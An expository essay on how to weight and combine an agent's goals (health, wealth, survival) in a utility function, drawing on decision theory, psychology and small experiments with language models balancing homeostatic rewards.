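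The same curve determines how the agent's exchange rate between health points and coins changes. An extra coin adds half as much utility when the agent has 400 coins as when it has 100, so it will pay about twice as many coins for the same improvement in health. The exchange rate is constant only if the agent is risk-neutral about both health points and coins, which Harsanyi's premises don't require.

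The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote his complaint that the theorem has "no independent concept of individual utilities". The utilities represent people's choices among gambles, and nothing in the theorem makes them proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two outcomes for a pair of people. In the first, each person has 5 units of well-being, and in the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is equal, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that a utilitarian needs the further claim that utility is linear in well-being. Similarly, a designer who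 adds up raw coins and health points needs the claim that utility is linear in both.

### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the planner already ranks gambles by expected utility, so it gives an agent with conflicting goals no reason to start doing so. Nisan's post *A fungibility theorem*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, tries to supply one with a result that Nisan credits to Stuart Armstrong. It concerns policies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible observation. Let $v_i(p)$ be the expected amount of value $i$ that the agent gets by following policy $p$. The theorem assumes that the agent can mix any two policies, for instance by tossing a coin at the start to decide which to follow. If $p$ is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every value and better on one, then $p$ maximises

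$$\sum_i c_i v_i(p)$$

for some constants $c_i$ that are all zero or positive, with at least one above zero.

To see why, suppose the agent has two goals and three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7) on them. Each policy is a point on a graph with one axis per goal. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an expected score of (5, 5), halfway along the line that joins them, and other mixtures of the three policies fill in the rest of the triangle. The triangle is a convex set, which means it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

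No point in the triangle is better than (7, 7) on one goal without being worse on the other. The points that would be better form a convex region above and to the right of (7, 7), and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. This line passes through (7, 7) and has the equation $c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 = k$. Neither $c_1$ nor $c_2$ can be negative, or the line would cut into the region of better points. Every policy in the triangle lies on the line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than (7, 7). With three goals a plane separates the regions, and with more than three a hyperplane does.

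The slope of the line gives the exchange rate between the goals. Several lines would work here, because (7, 7) has the highest weighted sum for any ratio $c_1/c_2$ between 3/7 and 7/3. The argument depends on the mixing assumption. If the only options were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), then (4, 4) would be Pareto-optimal, but it would not have the highest weighted sum for any choice of weights.

The theorem can give terrible advice if the agent applies it to the wrong quantities. A commenter on the post describes an agent that needs both food and water. With amounts $f$ and $w$, each up to 1,000, it survives for

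$$0.001f + 0.001w + \min(f, w)$$

days. It can have 1,000 units of one resource and none of the other, or 100 units of each. Any weighted sum of food and water favours 1,000 units of one, and the agent dies after a day. With 100 of each it would have lived for just over 100 days. Choosing the resource at random gives an expected 500 units of each, which looks better than 100 on both counts but still leaves the agent to die after a day.

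Others in the discussion replied that this agent cares about survival, and that food and water are only means to it. The theorem applies to things whose expected amount the agent wants to maximise, other things being equal. A bigger average supply of food is no use to an agent that gets it only when it has no water. Knowing that the agent wants more health and more coins isn't enough for a designer to tell whether they meet the theorem's condition.

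### Finding the weights

The fungibility theorem doesn't determine the weights either. Several commenters argued that this makes the theorem less useful, because an agent might have to decide which Pareto-optimal policy it wants before it can find the weights that select it, and by then it has already made the decision. An agent could also have a sensible rule that always picks a Pareto-optimal option but implies different weights for different sets of options.

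An agent with two goals might choose the option whose lower score is highest. On Monday its options score (6, 2) and (3, 3), and on Tuesday they score (2, 6) and (3, 3). It chooses (3, 3) both times. To match Monday's choice, a weighted sum must give the second goal at least three times the weight of the first. To match Tuesday's, it must do the reverse, so no single set of weights matches both choices.

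The reply was that an agent should choose its policy by considering all the situations it might face. If Monday's and Tuesday's options are equally likely, always taking (3, 3) gives an expected score of (3, 3), while taking (6, 2) and (2, 6) gives (4, 4). The agent does better on both goals by keeping its weights equal. The argument is good when the scores are utilities that the agent is willing to average. If they are units of food and water that it must consume the same day, a surplus of food on Monday won't make up for a shortage of water.

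Pareto-optimality is also a weak standard. Another commenter imagines three outcomes judged on ten values. The first scores 100 on one value and 0 on the rest, the second scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on the rest, and the third scores 99.98 and 45. The second beats the third on every value, so the third is not Pareto-optimal, but most people would still prefer it to the first. An agent that usually finds the third outcome may therefore be better than one that reliably finds a Pareto-optimal outcome but often ends up with the first. The theorem allows all the weight to go on one goal, which produces a lopsided result like the first.

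### Rough weights that predict well

If neither theorem determines the weights, it would help to know whether rough ones are good enough. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the best-known evidence that they are. It reviews studies in which people or formulas predicted a numerical result, such as a student's grades, from several pieces of information. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases, while an "improper" one uses weights from another source, such as intuition.

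Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested improper models on data from five studies. They put the predictors on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against the result. For each study they then generated 10,000 sets of random weights, and also tried giving every predictor the same weight. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the actual results:

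| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

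Equal weights beat the average human judge in every study. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four studies where Dawes reports a test on new cases. The exception had by far the most data, with 11 test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients. The grades came from only 90 students, with ten predictors. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal ones. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes a similar conclusion from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

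The ellipses are the most interesting case for a designer of utility functions. The experimenters had assigned each ellipse a value based on its size, eccentricity and greyness, using the formula $ij + jk + ik$. Every term is a product, yet a plain sum of the three features with equal weights had a correlation of 0.97 with the formula. Dawes argues that linear models work well when the outcome always changes in the same direction as a given predictor increases, whatever the values of the others. He thinks people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a linear model based on the features they had recorded did.

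### Why choosing is different from predicting

Dawes limits his claim about rough weights to predictors that are not negatively correlated. If $X$ and $Y$ are on the same standard scale and have a correlation of $r$, the correlation between $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ is

$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are standardized and have correlation $r$, the correlation between $2X + Y$ and $X + 2Y$ is 0.93 when $r$ is 0.5, and 0.80, the figure Dawes gives, when $r$ is zero. It falls to 0.5 when $r$ is −0.5 and to zero when $r$ is −0.8. Students with high test scores also tend to have good grades, so it matters little which of the two gets more weight. The weights matter more for an agent that has to choose between health and wealth, because once it has discarded every option that is worse than another on both, the remaining options offer more of one only with less of the other.

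Dawes illustrates this with a decision about police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be more likely to stop an attacker, and their opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these three ratings, so the researchers weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the current one and was less likely to injure people, and all parties accepted it.

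Dawes notes that only eight of the bullets were Pareto-optimal on stopping power and harm, and that any weighting would have chosen one of them. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from rejecting bullets that were worse in every way, which doesn't depend on exact weights, although the choice among the eight did. The ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting all three measures equally effectively counted harm about twice as much as stopping power.

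Dawes could also check his weights against the grades that students later received, whereas a designer's weights on health and wealth help define what counts as a good result. Correlations measure accuracy over many cases, so a formula can score well even if it handles a rare event badly. If that event is the agent's death, it may matter more than all the other cases.

Rough weights can still be adequate when the options are far apart in value. If the designer doubles the trading agent's survival weight from 1,000 to 2,000, the break-even risk for its trip falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. With either weight, the agent travels when the risk is 2% and stays at home when it is 6%. The error changes its decision only when the risk is between 3.0% and 4.9%.

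### When the weights should shift

All these arguments assume that the agent judges its goals with one set of beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that acts for two parties who disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. They know each other's views and still disagree. Critch shows that a Pareto-optimal policy must then maximise

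$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o]$$

after the machine has made observations $o$. Here $E_1$ is an expectation based on the first party's beliefs, and $P_1(o)$ is the probability that party would have given to those observations, given the machine's actions. The starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ don't change, but whoever predicted the observations better gains influence over what the machine does next.

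In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20.

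A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Whatever colour it sees, it gives the cake to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if her share is above 2/3, and divides it if her share is between the two. Critch's rule can start with equal weights. If the cake looks red, the rule multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. Bob agreed to this because he expected to win. Once he loses, he may want to change the robot's instructions, so the arrangement works only if he can't.

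The trading agent would face the same problem if it had two owners. Suppose one cares about its survival and thinks bandits attack on 6% of trips, while the other cares about coins and thinks they attack on 1%. The owners start with equal weights. After twenty trips without an attack, the cautious owner's share of the weight falls to about 26%, because the probability of twenty safe trips is $0.94^{20} \approx 0.29$ under that owner's estimate and $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ under the other's. If bandits had attacked on the first trip, the cautious owner's share would have risen to about 86% after that trip.

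If both parties have the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed for a single agent that uses one set of probabilities for all its goals. Twenty quiet trips should make it think the road is safer, which raises the expected utility of travelling without changing the weight on survival. Critch's result matters for a single agent only if it uses separate beliefs for different goals, for instance because different people built the parts that pursue those goals and each part makes its own predictions.

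## When the value of wealth depends on health

The trading agent values a point of health at 5 coins even when it is nearly dead. Suppose it starts with 10 health instead of 60. Resting brings it to 20 health and a utility of 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200. A successful trip leaves it with 5 health and a utility of 1,000 + 25 + 250 = 1,275, which a 2% chance of death reduces to 1,249.5. This is still higher than the utility of resting, so the agent sets out with hardly any health left. Its break-even risk rises from 4.9% to 75/1,275, or about 5.9%, because a sick agent has fewer health points to lose by dying.

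Multiplying health by wealth gives a different answer. Let the agent's utility be

$$U = \sqrt{H \times W}$$

if it is alive and 0 if it is dead. With 100 coins and the same 2% risk, its options score as follows:

| Starting health | Rest | Trip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | √(70 × 100) = 83.7 | 0.98 × √(55 × 250) = 114.9 | Travels |
| 10 | √(20 × 100) = 44.7 | 0.98 × √(5 × 250) = 34.6 | Rests |

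This agent stays home whenever its health is below about 16. At 10 health it would refuse the trip even on a perfectly safe road.

The new formula also has a serious fault. It assigns no utility to survival itself, so its break-even risk at 60 health is about 29%. Adding 566 to the utility of every outcome in which the agent lives would lower that risk to 4.9%, and the agent would still rest at 10 health.

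Unlike the linear formula, the square-root formula has diminishing returns, so each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. It also makes the attributes interact. If the agent has 100 coins, another coin adds about 0.39 when its health is 60 and 0.16 when its health is 10. A function can have either property without the other, so a change that gives the linear formula one of them may not give it the other.

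### When an agent can add its attributes

Economists have worked out which preferences an additive function can represent. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the agent's ranking of their levels doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The textbook chapter *Separability* distinguishes a weak version, in which this condition holds for each attribute on its own, from a strong version, in which it also holds for groups of attributes. Someone who always prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats satisfies the weak condition for price. But suppose a tenant prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500, and the beach flat when both cost £400. These preferences can still satisfy the weak version, but they violate the strong one because the ranking of size and location together depends on price.

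In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that an additive function can represent an agent's consistent ranking of all combinations of three or more attributes if and only if the ranking is strongly separable. The condition is slightly different for two attributes, and an infinite range of levels requires a further technical condition.

Debreu's theorem concerns choices between certain outcomes. For gambles, Peter Fishburn gave a stricter condition in the 1960s, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) made a standard part of decision analysis. Under additive independence, the agent cares only about the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and is indifferent to which levels occur together. Two lotteries like those in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem are enough to show a violation:

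| Lottery | 50% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 90 health, 400 coins | 10 health, 25 coins |
| Mixed | 90 health, 25 coins | 10 health, 400 coins |

An agent with an additive utility function must rank them equal, however curved its separate functions are. These are the expected utilities under four formulas for an agent that is certain to stay alive:

| Utility | Matched | Mixed |
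|---|---|---|
| 1,000 + 5H + W | 1,462.5 | 1,462.5 |
| √H + √W | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| √(H × W) | 102.8 | 55.3 |
| √(5H + W) | 18.9 | 21.5 |

The third agent prefers the matched lottery because coins are worth more to it when it is healthy. The fourth prefers the mixed one, which protects it from being sick and poor at the same time. Yet the fourth agent always trades a point of health for 5 coins and ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as the linear agent. The third agent ranks them in the same order as an agent with the additive utility log H + log W. A designer who watched these agents choose only between guaranteed outcomes would conclude that an additive function fits them all.

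Keeney and Raiffa also use a weaker condition, utility independence. It requires the agent to rank gambles over coins in the same order at every fixed level of health, and gambles over health in the same order at every fixed level of wealth. The utility function then has the form

$$U = k_1u_1(H) + k_2u_2(W) + k_{12}\,u_1(H)\,u_2(W)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ run from 0 to 1 and the three constants add up to 1. The matched lottery beats the mixed one by

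$$\tfrac{1}{2}k_{12}\,[u_1(90)-u_1(10)]\,[u_2(400)-u_2(25)]$$

so $k_{12}$ is positive if the agent prefers its health and wealth to rise and fall together, and negative if it prefers the opposite. If $k_{12}$ is zero, the function is additive.

*Separability* offers a defence of additive utility functions. If an agent's preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, the list may leave out some of what the agent ultimately wants. The trading agent may want coins only for the meals and comforts it can buy and enjoy, and a function that adds up the values of those might fit its preferences. This defence is plausible, but a designer would have to find such a list and measure everything on it, which is harder than counting health points and coins.

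A utility function that isn't additive can also require many more numbers, as in Samuel's checkers program. For ten independent yes-or-no desires, an additive function needs at most 20 numbers, while one with unrestricted interactions could need 1,024.

### Diminishing returns without interaction

Diminishing returns on health can by themselves make the agent rest at 10 health, so that choice doesn't establish an interaction between health and wealth. Suppose $80\sqrt{H}$ replaces $5H$ in the linear function. At 60 health, resting scores about 1,769 and the trip about 1,806, so the agent travels. At 10 health, resting scores 1,458 and the trip 1,400, so it rests. The function is still additive, and a coin is worth exactly 1 at every level of health.

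This agent will pay more for a point of health when it has less of it, about 5 coins at 60 health and nearly 13 at 10. The agent that multiplies health by wealth has a price of $W/H$, so if it owns 100 coins, it will pay 1.7 coins at 60 health and 10 coins at 10 health. The linear agent's price stays at 5 coins, which is why it accepts 150 coins in exchange for three-quarters of the health it could have had.

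Diminishing returns on wealth also give an agent a reason to stop earning. At 60 health and a 2% risk, the agent with the utility √(H × W) stops trading once it has more than about 460 coins. On a safe road it would stop at 550, because 150 more coins would no longer be worth the loss of health. The linear agent would keep travelling forever on a safe road, but on the dangerous road it stops at 2,325 coins, when it has too much to lose by dying.

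For a designer whose main worry is a sick agent that keeps working, a curved health term is therefore the simpler correction.

### What illness does to the value of money

The interaction between health and wealth matters more when an agent can move money between times of good and bad health, as people do with savings and insurance. Suppose an agent has an even chance of having 80 or 20 health next year and must decide now how to divide 200 coins between the two cases. Every split gives the linear agent the same expected utility. An agent with the utility √H + √W assigns 100 coins to each case. An agent with the utility √(H × W) assigns 160 coins to the healthy case and 40 to the sick one, because the same number of coins adds less to its utility when it is sick.

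*What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) estimated how illness changes the marginal utility of consumption for older Americans, which is the extra utility a person gets from spending a little more. It used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, and took their reports of their own well-being as a proxy for utility. It concentrated on people who were not working and had health insurance, because falling ill would have little effect on their income or medical bills.

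The study compared how much well-being fell when people with high and low long-term incomes developed chronic diseases. If the effects of health and wealth simply add, illness should reduce well-being by the same amount in both groups. If illness also makes spending less enjoyable, people with higher incomes should lose more. This comparison tests the same thing as the two lotteries, since an agent is indifferent between them exactly when falling from 90 to 10 health reduces its utility by the same amount with 400 coins as with 25.

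Finkelstein and colleagues first reported that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases lowers marginal utility by about 11%, relative to someone who has none, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 17%. The published version of *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* gives a range of 10% to 25%. For the agent with the utility √(H × W), an 11% decline corresponds to a fall in health from 60 to about 48. The size of the square-root formula's interaction is therefore plausible for moderate illness, although estimates based on chronic disease provide little evidence about someone close to death.

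Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, Viscusi and Evans (1990) asked chemical workers how much extra pay they would want for more dangerous work, and also concluded that serious injury lowers the marginal utility of income. In *Uncertain Health and Survival*, Lillard and Weiss (1997) studied the savings and spending of retired people and concluded that illness raises the marginal utility of consumption. Both effects are possible, since illness can take away the pleasure of travel or restaurants while creating a need for nursing and help at home.

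Relying on reported well-being also leaves room for doubt. If an agent's well-being is √(H × W), where H is health and W is wealth, the two interact, but their effects would appear to add if the agent reported the logarithm of its well-being. A survey scale could hide an interaction in the same way if it compresses high levels of well-being, or create one if it stretches them. Finkelstein and colleagues got similar results under a wide range of assumptions, so the choice of scale is less likely to account for the whole effect.

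For the trading agent, whether poor health raises or lowers the value of wealth depends on what is for sale. If a healer on the road charges 2 coins for a point of health, a sick agent has more use for coins than a healthy one. The designer could reflect this by raising the weight on wealth at low health, but it would be safer to include paying the healer among the agent's possible actions. The agent can then work out what the coins are worth, and won't overvalue them where there is no healer.

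### Health multiplied by length of life

Quality of health and length of life interact much more clearly, because good health is worthless to someone with no time left. In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) derived a utility function that combines the two. They were motivated by coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease, where the best treatment can depend on how much lifespan a patient would give up for better health. Under plausible independence conditions, the function is "quasi-additive" and contains a product term like the one in Keeney and Raiffa's formula.

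The product can then take over the whole function. Replace health and wealth in the earlier formula with years of life $T$ and quality of health $Q$:

$$U = k_1u_1(T) + k_2u_2(Q) + k_{12}\,u_1(T)\,u_2(Q)$$

If a patient has zero years left, the quality of those years makes no difference, so $k_2$ must be zero. The rest is a product:

$$U = u_1(T)\,[k_1 + k_{12}u_2(Q)]$$

The first factor depends only on length of life and the second only on health. A weighted sum of years and quality could not replace the product, because it would assign value to excellent health that lasts zero years.

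Health services often use a simpler version, the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies years of life by a quality score, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Ten years at a quality of 0.6 count as 6, and seven years at 0.9 count as 6.3. This version follows if the patient is risk-neutral about years of life in every state of health. Utility must then be a straight line in $T$ for each $Q$, and all the lines must meet at zero years, so utility is a quality score multiplied by $T$.

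Assuming risk neutrality means assuming that a patient is indifferent between ten years for certain and an even chance of five or fifteen, but many patients would take the ten. *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* therefore emphasizes functions with a constant proportional attitude to risk, such as a power of $T$. With $\sqrt{T}$, the ten certain years have a utility of 3.16 and the gamble has an expected utility of 3.05. People's stated preferences appeared consistent with the proposed form.

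The trading agent's survival term ignores the quality and length of the life the agent has left. It adds 1,000 for being alive, whether the agent can expect one more day at 5 health or thirty years at 95. To make the agent value its life as these patients do, a designer would replace the constant with a term based on the expected quality and length of its remaining life.

### Set points with a penalty for excess

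For some needs, more is not always better. An animal can be too hot as well as too cold, and can eat too much as well as too little. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps such quantities close to a set point. A simple way to put it into a utility function is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the set point $x^*$:

$$-c\,(x - x^*)^2$$

If the set point for an agent's energy is 80 and $c$ is 0.1, a fall from 70 to 65 lowers utility by 12.5, while a fall from 20 to 15 lowers it by 62.5. A rise from 90 to 95 also lowers it by 12.5. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to eat as it gets hungrier, and a reason to stop once it has eaten enough.

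*Research agenda for training aligned AIs* recommends such functions for bounded needs, and functions with diminishing returns for goals such as money that have no natural upper limit. The argument is that an agent with enough of one thing will turn to another, which should prevent extreme behaviour. Pihlakas (2024) builds tests for AI agents around the same two ideas in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, using a simple grid world.

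A set point provides diminishing returns, but if the designer simply adds the separate penalties, health and wealth still don't interact, so the agent remains indifferent between the matched and mixed lotteries. The designer still has to choose $c$, which determines how many coins a given shortage is worth. A penalty for excess only makes sense where excess does harm. With a health set point of 80, the trading agent would refuse free treatment that raised its health to 100.

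### Language models with two needs to balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether large language models act sensibly when they receive rewards of this kind. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model was given the rules and a full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model played each task ten times, with 100 steps per run.

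Both models mostly succeeded at the simplest homeostasis task, which was to keep one internal level near its target by choosing how much to eat. The level also changed at random and tended to drift downwards. The reward was the amount eaten, minus 10 times the level's distance from the target if that distance was more than 10.

The next task had two such levels, which didn't affect each other. Both models sometimes pushed one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level under control while it ate more and more for the second:

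| Step | Amount eaten for the second level | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 44 | 75 | 871 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99 the model earned 325 for eating and lost 109,840 for the excess. In another run it kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 232 above its target. Eating nothing would have corrected the excess, since the level drifts down by itself. The models did this without trouble when there was only one level.

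A further task tested diminishing returns. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, split between two resources however it liked. It started with totals of 110 and 120, and its reward for each resource was the increase in the base-1.01 logarithm of that resource's total. It also received a penalty for letting the totals grow apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first resource and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. It earned a harvest reward of about 0.9 for its last ten units, and would have earned 6.3 by putting them into the other resource. Its harvest rewards for the whole run came to about 254, but would have come to 337 if it had finished with equal totals. By the last step, the penalty for imbalance had reached 460.

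Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the instructions improved the results but did not prevent the failures. In one run with this hint, GPT-4o mini finished with 125 of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models' training may have added different rewards together linearly. Putting everything into one goal is often the best way to maximize a linear sum, and the models may have kept doing this after training. Their second explanation is that a model may start to copy its own recent answers instead of following the instructions. This seems to fit the run in the table better, where the amounts eaten often rose by exactly 5 at a time, as if the model were continuing a number sequence.

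The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well set points would work inside an agent. The models only read the rewards and had not been trained to maximise them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models on curved reward functions, which would be a more direct test. They describe individual runs without giving overall failure rates, and the results may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026.

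### Protecting the worst-off goal

Another way to keep an agent from neglecting a goal is to judge each action by the goal it serves worst. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert discuss how to turn an action's scores on several goals into one number, with the example of an agent that should make money without damaging its surroundings. They favour a "soft maximin" approach. The strict maximin rule chooses the action whose lowest score is highest and ignores all the other scores. A soft version gives the lowest score the most influence but lets the others count. One standard formula is

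$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_i e^{-kv_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the action's score on goal $i$ and $k$ determines how strict the rule is.

Suppose one action scores 9 and 1 on two goals, and another scores 5 and 4. A plain sum ranks the first higher, by 10 to 9. With $k = 1$, the soft rule gives the first action 1.0 and the second 3.7, so the more balanced action ranks higher. With $k = 0.05$, the rule is so soft that the first action ranks higher again. The designer now chooses a single number instead of a set of weights, but that number can still determine which action ranks higher.

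For the trading agent, the strict rule uses the lower of a health score, $H/100$, and a wealth score, $W/250$. At 60 health, resting scores 0.70 for health and 0.40 for wealth, while a safe return from the trip scores 0.55 and 1.00. The lower scores are 0.40 for resting and 0.55 for the trip, so the agent travels, even after a 2% deduction for the risk of death. At 10 health, the lower scores are 0.20 for resting and 0.05 for the trip, so it rests. The square-root formula leads to the same choices.

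The maximin rule's choices depend on the scales, however. Suppose the designer divides wealth by 2,500 instead of 250. When health is 10, resting then scores 0.20 on health and 0.04 on wealth, while the trip scores 0.05 and 0.10. The lowest score is 0.04 for resting and 0.05 for the trip, so the agent travels. Units matter in a weighted sum too, but the maximin rule has no visible weights to adjust, so the effect of the scales is easy to overlook.

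### Urges and emotions

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner took a different approach in PSI, his theory of how people regulate their actions. Programmers have also used the theory to build artificial agents. A PSI agent has bodily needs such as food and water, a social need for acceptance by others, and needs for certainty and competence. Each need has a target value, and the urge to meet it is proportional to how far the agent is from that target, so an agent that has eaten enough has no urge to eat, however good the food.

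An urge of this kind is closely related to the squared penalty. If the penalty for a shortage is $c(x^* - x)^2$, the benefit per unit of a small increase in $x$ is $2c(x^* - x)$, which is proportional to the shortage. But a PSI agent pursues one motive at a time, rather than adding up an action's benefits for all its needs. It compares possible motives by the strength of each urge and the agent's chance of satisfying it. If it multiplies the two, an urge of 0.9 to repair an injury with a 50% chance of success scores 0.45, and beats an urge of 0.5 to eat with an 80% chance, which scores 0.40. A threshold keeps small changes in the other motives from making the agent switch repeatedly.

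This makes the value of food depend strongly on health. While a serious injury is the leading motive, gathering food counts for little, though the agent may still take food it comes across. But like the animal in Tyrrell's drive model, a PSI agent can miss good compromises. The evidence for PSI is also limited. Researchers have fitted its emotional model to the behaviour of people with different personalities, but a theory with so many adjustable parameters can fit many patterns of behaviour.

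Emotions can also change the weights. In *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002) describe an agent's decision by its beliefs about the present, its available actions, its predictions of what each action will lead to, and its utility function. An emotion is a change to one or more of these. Panic may make an agent consider only short plans, and anger may limit it to aggressive actions. The utility function is a weighted sum over attributes such as wealth, fame and health, and an emotion can change it by altering the weights. *Emotions and personality in agent design and modeling* (2002) extends the scheme by defining a personality as a set of emotional states and the rules for moving between them.

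Fear could correct the trading agent's mistake by raising its weight on health. At 10 health and a 2% risk, the agent rests if that weight is above about 8.3, so a fear of illness that raised it from 5 to 12 would be enough. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz define melancholy as a state that makes no outcome more desirable than before and may make all of them less so. If melancholy lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount, the agent's choices stay the same and the mistake remains. In their description of severe depression, every outcome has a utility of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

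An agent whose weights change with its mood judges future outcomes by its present mood. Suppose it is calm, has 60 health and 100 coins, and can take a job that will lower its health to 10 and pay 300 coins. With weights of 5 on health and 1 on coins, it accepts, because it gains 300 and loses only 250. Once it is sick and frightened, its weight on health rises to 12, and it values the 50 points it lost at 600 coins. An agent with the curved utility function √(H × W) refuses the job, which would lower its utility from 77.5 to 63.2, because the function already accounts for how much more health will be worth when the agent is sick.

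A dealer could also exploit the agent's changing moods by buying a point of health from it for 6 coins while it is calm, frightening it, and selling the point back for 11. A designer can prevent this by making the weight depend on the agent's actual health instead of its mood, and by having the agent judge each outcome by the health it would have afterward. The result is a single curved utility function that already includes the effect of fear.

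## A survival term that outweighs everything else

A designer can also make the trading agent more careful by raising its weight on survival instead of its weight on health. Putting survival above everything else can mean several things. If survival has a very large but finite weight, a big enough reward can still outweigh a small risk of death. Under lexical priority, no reward makes up for any added risk, and health and wealth matter only between equally safe options. If survival has infinite value, the agent cannot rank safe options above dangerous ones.

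### A weight of one million

Suppose the designer raises the survival weight from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and changes nothing else. At 60 health and 100 coins, resting now scores 1,000,450 and a safe return from the trip scores 1,000,525, so the break-even risk is

$$p = \frac{75}{1{,}000{,}525} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}340}$$

Survival has become a dominant term, meaning its weight is so large that it decides almost every choice between options with different chances of survival. The agent would still accept a 2% risk of death for about 20,500 coins, whereas the original agent needed only 105.

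If resting is slightly dangerous too, the agent rests whenever it estimates that the trip's risk is higher by more than about 1 in 13,340. Its estimates can easily be off by more than that. Suppose the road is as safe as the agent's home, but the agent overestimates the risk of the trip by 1 in 10,000. The error takes about 100 points off the trip's score, which is more than the 75 points the trip is worth, so the agent stays at home. An underestimate of the same size can make it take a trip that it should avoid under its own weights.

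Such small errors are hard to correct from experience. Even if 40,000 earlier travellers had all returned safely, that would only just rule out a risk of 1 in 13,340 at the usual 95% confidence level.

Each mistake loses only 75 points out of a million on the agent's own scale, so the harm comes from repetition. An agent that overestimates the danger of the road every day never earns a coin, even though each day's decision is nearly optimal on that scale.

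Even larger weights cause rounding errors. Many programs use a 32-bit number format that keeps only about seven significant digits. With a survival weight of 100 billion, such a program rounds the totals for resting and for a safe return to the same number, so the agent has no reason to earn coins even on a perfectly safe road.

### Gold and death in the Wumpus world

A designer can also make death too cheap. The Wumpus world is a teaching game in which an agent searches a cave for gold while avoiding pits and a monster called the wumpus. *Wumpus World*, a browser version based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives 1,000 points for leaving with the gold and takes away 1,000 for dying. Each move costs one point. Leaving these small costs aside, an even chance of gold or death has an expected score of

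$$0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 0$$

which is also the score for doing nothing. The agent should therefore take any gamble for the gold that it has a better than even chance of surviving. The browser version also deducts 100 points for leaving without the gold, so an agent would accept a risk of death of up to 55% to avoid going home empty-handed.

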